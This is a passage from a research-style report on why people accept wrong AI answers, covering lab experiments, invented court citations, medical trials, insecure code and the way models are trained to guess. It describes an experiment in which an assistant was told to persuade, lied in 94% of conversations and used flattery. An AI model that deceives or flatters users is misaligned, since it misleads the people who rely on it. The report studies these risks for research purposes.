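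| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment rule explained once (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder at every question (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Reminder, and AI answer shown unasked (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Paid participants with AI asked for its advice less often than unpaid ones (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, in the experiment with reminders) and got more answers right. But they still answered nearly every question. In that experiment, they were right on 16% of questions and wrong on 76%, an average loss of 6 cents per question under the payment rule, compared with half a cent for paid participants without AI.

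Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments. Payment made people somewhat more willing to decline and AI made them much less willing, and the two effects were largely independent.

Across the unpaid groups, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. If people had consulted the AI only when they had no idea of the answer, the number of right answers would hardly have fallen, so many must have given up an answer they knew or stopped trying to remember once an answer was available.

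Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Nobody told them how reliable the AI was or whether their answers were right, and they had no obvious reason to suspect it would be unusually bad at questions about films. In that respect they resembled the "blind" user from the previous section.

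The confidence ratings support this reading. In the one experiment that collected them, paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, compared with 37.7 for those without AI. Under this payment rule, anyone more than 50% confident should answer, so answering was mostly sensible given what the participants with AI believed. Their mistake was to be so confident when they were right only 17% of the time. Paying people to be careful does little to correct a false belief if they cannot discover that it is false.

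### Feedback without payment

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran the complementary test in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, telling some participants the right answers and paying nobody for accuracy.

Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of these questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, the assistant built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the main measure was whether the participant switched answers.

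Jones and colleagues instructed this assistant to persuade people of its assigned answer as effectively as possible and allowed it to state falsehoods. When its assigned answer was false, it made false statements in 94% of conversations and gave up its position in only 8%. Both this assistant and the chatbot with the false survival ranking in Liu and colleagues' experiment were told to win the argument, unlike a model that is simply mistaken.

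The third experiment, with 420 undergraduates, gave the clearest results. For the final question, the researchers picked the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so anyone who switched gave up a right answer they had been nearly sure of. Some participants talked with the assistant, and others saw only a one-line hint from it that stated the supposedly correct answer without any argument.

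| Share who switched to the wrong answer | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

People who learned the right answer after each question discounted the assistant that was always wrong, but the others did not. The difference between 48% and 38% among the others is small enough to be due to chance.

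Two smaller experiments, with 123 and 128 undergraduates, used a final question that the participant had been unsure about. The always-wrong assistant persuaded 61% of people who had received feedback and 89% of those who had not. About 40% would have switched by chance, since their initial answers were close to guesses. Four confirmed errors in a row were therefore not enough to make people ignore the assistant when they were unsure of the answer.

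Participants trusted the assistant much less than their reliance on it suggests. The group that followed it 61% of the time rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

Participants without feedback also resisted some bad arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, which covered questions they felt sure about, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But resisting a false claim didn't make them warier of the assistant in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants may have been sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

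If so, a user who catches one of a chatbot's errors may not become much more cautious about its other answers. The refund customer might correct the assistant's wrong departure time and still believe what it tells her about refunds.

The experiment's percentages depend heavily on the instruction to persuade, so they are poor estimates of how often people accept ordinary errors. The hints contain no persuasion, so they may give a lower limit. Even so, 16% to 19% of people without feedback gave up a nearly certain right answer. People probably accept an ordinary wrong answer more often than a hint and less often than one argued in the conversation, because it comes with reasons but nobody has told the model to defend it.

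The effect of feedback is more likely to carry over, because it appeared both in conversations and with hints alone. Jones and colleagues conclude that people learn how reliable an assistant's answers are, much as they would with a weather forecast, and don't need to get to know the assistant to be influenced by its record.

### Why a wrong answer looks right

People without feedback have to judge an answer by its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about reliability is lost between the model and the reader.

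When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. The researchers treated the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, then asked the model to explain that option. In their illustrative example, the model gives option C a probability of 46% and writes an explanation of why C is correct. A reader who sees only the explanation judges C 95% likely to be right. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the explanation conveys the model's 46% confidence.

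Steyvers and colleagues use two measures to compare a model's confidence in its answers with people's estimates of how likely those answers are to be right. The calibration gap is how much worse people's estimates match the actual rate of right answers than the model's confidence does. The discrimination gap is how much worse people's estimates separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets five of ten questions right, with 80% confidence in each right answer and 40% in each wrong one, while a reader thinks each answer is 85% likely to be right. The reader is far too confident on average and can't tell which answers to check.

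Researchers showed 122 people default explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and showed another 179 people explanations reworded to match the model's own confidence. The questions came from trivia and from academic exams in subjects where most participants lacked expertise. People who saw the default explanations overestimated how often the models were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. With the reworded explanations, people's confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that their default explanations left out.

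The overestimation arose partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions overall right. A participant who expected a chatbot to be right 80% of the time may have had a fair idea of chatbots in general but been wrong about this selection. That objection doesn't apply to the effect of length, since the researchers varied the length themselves. The models are now old, but readers still have little besides the text to judge by.

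Length can't be the only cue, because Jones and colleagues found that longer conversations were no more persuasive than shorter ones, although conversations persuaded people more than twice as often as one-line hints. In a fourth experiment, they compared a language model with human advisors who were given the same instruction to persuade. They recruited adults online, gave all of them feedback, and called both kinds of advisor "an advisor". The model persuaded people 83% of the time, and the humans 65%.

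The model's messages were about four times as long as the humans' and used mathematics much more often (in 59% of conversations, against 13%). The model also stated fewer falsehoods when arguing for the truth, so some of its advantage came from better arguments. The gap was already there in the first conversation, before either kind of advisor had a track record.

Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. When the assistant flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that the participant would agree were about two and a half times as high. Flattery may not have caused the agreement, because the researchers didn't assign it at random and the assistant may have used it more with participants who were already easy to persuade.

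*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, reports an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence that an AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was gone, and feedback only partly reduced it.

### Who follows wrong answers

Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys and engages in effortful thinking. In the pooled data from Shaw and Nave's experiments, the odds that someone would follow a chatbot's wrong answer, rather than reject it and solve the puzzle, were roughly half as high for each additional standard deviation in need for cognition. Higher scores on a short intelligence test had a somewhat stronger effect in the same direction. For each additional standard deviation in trust in AI, the odds of following the wrong answer were more than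 four times as high.

The results of the individual experiments are less consistent. In the first, need for cognition didn't reliably predict whether people followed a wrong answer once they had asked for it. People with a higher need for cognition opened the chat less often, so some of their protection came from not asking. In the second, trust predicted whether people followed wrong answers, but need for cognition and intelligence did not. The link with trust is hard to interpret because participants rated their trust after the puzzles, and having just relied on the chatbot may have led them to rate it more highly.

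Jones and colleagues also found that need for cognition helped only slightly. A person one standard deviation below average was about 4 percentage points easier to persuade. Feedback made a far larger difference in the same experiments.

Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability got more questions right at the start, but the assistant persuaded them just as easily as the others. This is weak evidence about real experts, because the participants were mostly undergraduates and only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced".

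People's confidence in the particular answer mattered more than their general knowledge. The data from all four experiments imply that someone who is 50% confident is about as easy to move towards a false answer as towards a true one. At 90% confidence, the true answer has an advantage of about 17 points. But people were that confident in only about a fifth of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

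AI may make it harder for people to tell when they are personally at risk. Koch summarises experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, who gave people reasoning problems like those in American law school admission tests. Normally the weakest performers overrate themselves the most, but this pattern weakened or disappeared among people who used a language model. They scored about 3 points above the norm but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

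### When most answers are right

The assistants in these experiments were much worse than the ones people normally use. The chatbot used for the puzzles was wrong half the time, and the one used for the film questions was nearly always wrong. Error rates that high make relying on the AI look foolish in hindsight and ignoring it look wise.

In the first puzzle experiment, people got 71.0% of puzzles right when the chatbot was right, 31.5% when it was wrong, and 45.8% on their own. If they treated its answers the same way whatever its overall reliability, access to it would raise their accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, they would score about 69%. The largest loss would then come from underreliance, because on nearly half the puzzles they never asked it.

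In the second puzzle experiment, Shaw and Nave found that 170 of the 485 participants used the chat once or never. Without a time limit, these people got 51.5% of the puzzles right, and whether the chatbot was right or wrong made little difference. Regular users got 80.0% right when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, so they would average about 50% with a chatbot that was right half the time. If it were right 95% of the time, regular users would average 77% and the others would gain almost nothing.

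These calculations assume that people would treat a reliable chatbot like an unreliable one, which they probably wouldn't. Jones and colleagues' helpful assistant comes closest to ordinary use, because it was right four times before it argued for something false. Among people who had learned that it was right each time, 67% gave up a right answer they were nearly certain of, compared with 38% of those who hadn't learned this. When participants were initially unsure and had feedback, the same kind of assistant persuaded 96% of those it gave a false final answer, though this figure comes from only 24 people.

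So feedback protected people from a bad assistant but made them more vulnerable to a rare error by a good one. This may be rational, since a good record is a reason to rely on an assistant. But people who get feedback on a model that is right 95% of the time would mostly learn to accept its answers, including the wrong ones.

People also rarely get quick feedback on an answer outside the laboratory. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask about things they don't know, and that the outcome of financial or career advice may come late and have several possible causes. The refund customer, for example, learns that the answer she got was wrong only when the airline rejects her form.

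In other respects, the experiments may overstate how often people accept wrong answers. Ordinary users can look things up, but Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids, and Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted to consulting an outside source. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people checked elsewhere. The acceptance rates therefore mostly measure how well people catch errors by thinking, and are little guide to how many would open a link to the fare rules. The stakes were also tiny, at 10 or 20 cents per question, or nothing.

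The errors were also unusual. They were tempting wrong answers to puzzles, obscure details that few people could check from memory, or falsehoods that a model had been instructed to defend. None of the experiments sampled the errors that people meet in everyday use, so it would be wrong to multiply the 79.8% by a model's published error rate to estimate how many people will act on false answers. Marcoccia and colleagues list advice that is usually correct among the cases they have not tested. An airline that wanted to know how many customers would act on its assistant's mistakes would have to test its own assistant, using the mistakes it actually makes.

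## Overreliance in professional work and everyday products

Professionals usually have much more at stake than the participants in those experiments. A lawyer can be fined or suspended for citing a court decision that doesn't exist, and can check whether a decision exists by searching for its name in a legal database. Even so, courts have recorded hundreds of filings that cite invented decisions.

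### Invented cases in court filings

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury suit against an airline in New York. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents because their research subscription covered few federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned these decisions, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly for how they behaved after the decisions were questioned.

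Similar cases kept appearing, although Simon Willison, a programmer who wrote about the case at the time, had assumed that the publicity would warn other lawyers off. Two years later, Willison (2025) reported 116 of them from 12 countries, using *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database run by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. The database had reached 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Of these, 1,492 came from the United States, where 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The American lawyer cases numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

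Charlotin includes a case if a court found or implied that someone had relied on material a model made up, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. Nearly every entry is therefore an instance of overreliance, but the database can't show how common overreliance is, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. The American lawyer cases rose about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025. If the number of AI-assisted filings also rose fifteenfold, each of those filings was as likely as before to cite an invented case. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, which would raise the count even if lawyers had become more careful.

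The true number is certainly higher than the count. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that many invented citations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search.

The database does show how the mistake reaches the court. In one trademark case, 14 of the 60 decisions cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, according to *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In Louisiana, a lawyer's clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result unread, with seven quotations still false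 or misrepresented, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Both lawyers had reason to think a check was needed, but they left it to a model. Some participants in Liu and colleagues' survival-ranking task likewise took their doubts back to the chatbot.

Other people don't reliably catch the error either. In a California custody dispute over a Labrador, one lawyer cited two invented cases, the opposing firm copied them into a draft order, and a judge signed it. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, said in the Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) that lawyers used to expect the other side to spin the record, but that citing a nonexistent case was basically unheard of. Lawyers therefore had little reason to check whether the cases cited by the other side existed.

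The inequality for when checking pays may explain some of this. Looking up 60 case names might take an hour, worth perhaps $300. Vaquill reports a median of $3,000 among the American lawyer cases with a recorded dollar amount. If that were the lawyer's whole loss, checking would pay only if the chance of someone catching an invented case in the brief were above 10%, and a lawyer who believes that models rarely invent cases would estimate a lower chance. The lawyer also risks their reputation, and the client can lose far more. In the trademark case, the judge entered a default judgment against the client.

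Looking up case names would also miss many of the errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors from the database, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real ones, and 20% were false quotations. Someone has to read the decision to find the last two kinds. This is still necessary with research tools built for lawyers, for which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites error rates of 17% to 33%.

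Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that half of the firms were solo practices and another 39.5% had no more than 25 lawyers. These figures alone don't show that small firms are more careless, because that would also require knowing what share of AI-assisted filings come from small firms. Large firms may also make the same mistakes but have junior staff who catch them before filing.

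### Physicians given faulty advice

Trials in medicine avoid the denominator problem because the researchers know which advice was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All of them had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could use conventional references and choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

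Other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

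The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the difference between the groups may come from help that the second group didn't get, rather than harm from being misled. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis alone, and missed it again with bad advice, lowers the second group's score even though the advice didn't make the diagnosis worse. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it shows that 20 hours of training doesn't make people immune to bad advice, but not whether training helps.

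A follow-up trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with the rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result may mean that physicians can catch more errors when prompted to look. But the traffic light also showed them which recommendations three other models doubted, and the trial can't separate the two explanations.

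### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which the model's errors were its own rather than planted. The researchers built an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and answers with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each took 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and answered again.

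Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. The physicians' behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one source supported the assistant's answer:

| | Physician wrong at first, assistant right | Physician right at first, assistant wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A source seemed to support the answer | Switched to the right answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) | Gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%) |
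| No source seemed to support it | Switched to the right answer in 17 of 50 cases (34%) | Gave up the right answer in 2 of 25 cases (8%) |

Chanda and colleagues emphasise the 15 cases in which a physician dropped a correct answer after reading a source that seemed to support a wrong one. They fairly call this a safety risk, but it was reasonable for the physicians to give weight to the sources. The assistant was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others. In the top row of the table, the assistant was right in 121 of the 144 cases where only one of the two was right.

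The larger loss came from underreliance. The assistant's own accuracy, calculated from the published counts, was about 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it. Even without a supporting source, the assistant was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements in the bottom row, but the physicians followed it in only 17 of those 50.

That doesn't mean physicians should copy such a tool. The questions came from public question sets, which the model may have seen in training, and they listed possible answers, which physicians don't get with real patients. The researchers also did not assign the sources at random. They told physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but someone who had already accepted the answer may have judged the source more favorably. The 65% comes from 23 decisions, with a confidence interval from about 47% to 83%.

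### Members of the public with medical questions

Patients get poor results from medical chatbots for a different reason. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

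When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and picked the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

Most of the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% comes from causes other than overreliance. Many people left out symptoms the model needed, so it responded to an incomplete description. In about two thirds of the conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition, usually among other suggestions, but many people left it out of their answer. By this report's definitions, that is underreliance, or at least a failure to pick out the good suggestion. Overreliance accounts only for cases where the person adopted a wrong suggestion from the model.

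The distinction affects which remedies are likely to work. If someone never mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a question from the model about it might help a good deal, while a warning to double-check the model would do little.

### Code that works but isn't safe

Programmers can run the model's output, which should make errors easier to catch, but insecure code usually runs fine. In an early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

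That assistant is long obsolete. Programmers now often use coding agents, which read a project, write a whole feature and test it. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 200 tasks from real software projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but only 10.5% of the tasks got code that was also secure, so about five in six of its working solutions had a security hole. Human programmers had previously introduced a vulnerability on each of these tasks, so the rate for ordinary work is surely lower, and newer models may do better. But a programmer who accepts any code that passes the functional tests would have accepted all of those holes.

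This benchmark measures how often agents make errors, not how often people accept them. The closest evidence on acceptance is usage data. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* that new users of its coding agent let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

That could reflect growing complacency, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in, which could catch more errors or fewer. The logs don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, or how many errors remained in the code they kept. Experienced users may also have been the people who found the agent reliable for their kind of work.

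Invented package names are easier to count. Spracklen and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and checked whether the packages the code called for existed. The share that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came up again in all ten attempts. This repetition makes the attack described earlier practical.

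Some people install these packages. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, registered an empty package under one name that models kept inventing, and reported in 2024 that it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. An unknown share of those downloads came from automated systems that copy or scan new packages. But he also found the instruction to install it in the documentation of a public code repository from the Chinese company Alibaba, so at least one team had passed the invented name on to other programmers.

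### Opening sources and questioning answers

Search users can often check an AI summary by clicking a link. *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (Pew Research Center, 2025) used browsing records from 900 American adults in March 2025. On pages with an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and a source inside the summary in 1%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

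Few people, then, check a summary against its sources. This is weak evidence of overreliance, because the records don't show which summaries were wrong, and for most searches a check wouldn't be worth the time. Google also shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others, so the summaries don't account for all of the difference between 8% and 15%.

The refund customer is in a similar position if the assistant links to the fare rules. Going by these figures, an airline can't assume that many customers will open the link, though they might be more willing to when hundreds of dollars depend on the answer.

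Providers can see in conversations whether users question the model's output. In its *AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic analysed nearly 10,000 conversations with Claude for signs of careful use. When Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a document or a small application, users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question its reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Users may be less critical of polished output, or they may check it in ways the conversation doesn't record, such as reading the document or running the application.

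### Reported incidents

Incident databases cover all these settings. Ibrahim and colleagues had three models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) label the AI Incident Database, and the models unanimously flagged 147 of the 1,339 incidents (11%) as overreliance. The models received only each incident's title and description, and were told to exclude scams, privacy violations and plain technical failures in which no one had relied too much on the system.

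To test the labels, one of the researchers classified 100 incidents without seeing the models' votes and agreed with the models on 78. The reported rates imply that the researcher found overreliance in 26 of the 37 incidents the models had flagged and in 11 of the 63 they had not.

Across the whole database, those two kinds of error would produce an undercount, because there are many more unflagged incidents than flagged ones. At the same rates, about 100 of the 147 flagged incidents would be correctly flagged, and about 200 of the other 1,192 would have been missed. The total would be around 310, or 23% of the database instead of 11%. This estimate is shaky because it depends on one person's judgement of 100 short descriptions, and the paper gives the number of flagged incidents among those 100 as 50, which doesn't match the 37 in its results. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the labels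 only to describe trends.

Even if every incident were labelled correctly, uneven reporting would still skew the data, a problem that also affects OWASP's incident-weighted ranking. Errors in court filings are discovered unusually often because the opposing side is paid to find mistakes and the judge records the result. A patient who follows bad advice and recovers slowly, or a traveller who never claims a refund she was owed, will probably not appear in the data. Rising counts could mean more overreliance, more AI use or more journalists looking for stories.

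### Whether expertise protects

The clearest comparison by experience level comes from radiology, though the advice in it didn't come from a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

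| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience helped almost entirely when it was wrong. Even so, the very experienced group lost 37 points. The design resembles that of Jones and colleagues, in which a helpful assistant earned trust with four right answers before arguing for a wrong one.

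Experts may also have less to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians but did not improve the specialists' results. Biased output removed much of the benefit. If a hospital gives everybody the same tool, the people it helps most may therefore also be those least able to notice its mistakes.

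Expertise seems to protect people mainly when it lets them form their own answer to compare with the model's. An experienced radiologist can look at the image and disagree. A lawyer can't judge a citation this way because, as Charlotin told the news agency AFP, nobody remembers every past case. The lawyer's expertise is in knowing how to check the citation, which helps only if the lawyer does so. The same is probably true of a programmer who sees an unfamiliar package name.

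No evidence from ordinary work yet shows how often people accept wrong answers from language models. Courts count only errors that got through and were caught later, usage logs record what people did but not whether the answer was wrong, and the physician trials used written cases in which no patient could be harmed. A law firm could measure its own rate by keeping every citation its AI tools produce, looking up a random sample, and counting how many of the false ones remained in the version a lawyer was about to file.

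## What model providers can change

A provider can reduce wrong answers by training a model to be more accurate or to decline more questions. It can also affect how often users accept wrong answers, because training shapes how confident an answer sounds and how readily the model agrees with the user. These changes reach every application built on the model, including those whose developers are unaware of overreliance.

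### Fewer errors

Providers publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's testing and risks. For the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI compared three models on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and had an AI grader with web access look for errors. AIgazine, a news site, reported the results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
| --- | --- | --- |
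| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

OpenAI has since released newer models, but the middle row is still relevant to developers. An airline that moved its assistant from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 may have given its customers more wrong answers.

Some errors would remain even if the training text contained no mistakes, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They imagine using the model's own probabilities to sort true statements from plausible false ones, with equal numbers of each. For a model that fits its training text well, they prove that, roughly,

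rate of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in the sorting test

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that make correct spellings easy to tell from incorrect ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

An airline's fare rules, like birthdays but unlike spelling, are arbitrary and appear in few documents. The airline can also change them at short notice.

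### Why models guess

Later stages of training can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that providers have a reason to limit this training, because a model's reputation depends on benchmarks that score "I don't know" as a failure. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, even a guess at a stranger's birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining.

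OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, illustrates the problem with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

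Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and the scoring backs this up: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t

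For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints it as 2, which is a slip.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Score for abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | 0 |

At this penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 78 = −56 on 100 SimpleQA questions and o4-mini would score 24 − 225 = −201. These scores are a little unfair because neither model was told about a penalty. But gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, overtakes o4-mini at a much lower penalty, once a wrong answer loses more than about 4% of the points a right answer earns.

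This argument shows that providers have an incentive to train models that guess, but not that the incentive explains how models behave. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on this test, so it evidently considers more than leaderboard rankings, though they may still matter a good deal. According to the blog Live in the Future, OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 got 57% of questions right on AA-Omniscience, another knowledge benchmark, but gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten of the rest.

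### What abstention costs

The same team published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* in 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It adds an experiment with four leading models on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In one condition, each model simply answered. In another, it answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The published scores imply these approximate percentages:

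| Model | Answering once: right / wrong / declined | Declining when its answers disagree: right / wrong / declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

(GPT-5's 44% error rate is much higher than the 7.3% in the earlier table mainly because SimpleQA asks harder questions, such as the years in which General Santa Anna was vice president.)

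For every 100 questions, the consistency check removed 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers and 7 of its right ones. That is worthwhile for most purposes, but it would lower GPT-5's place on an accuracy leaderboard. The check also causes some underreliance by design, since people can't use the right answers they no longer see.

The researchers also told the models how wrong answers would count. Under a rule equivalent to losing 1 point per error, and without the consistency check, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 points per 100 questions and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

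Models differ widely in how well they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe and allowed them to answer "NA". The models classified the nonexistent species anyway in 33.6% of responses. The rate was 0.5% for OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and 92% for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Both are small models, so size can't explain the difference. Invented species are an easier case than the refund customer's question, however, because a model can decline whenever it finds the species name unfamiliar, and nothing in the customer's question is unfamiliar.

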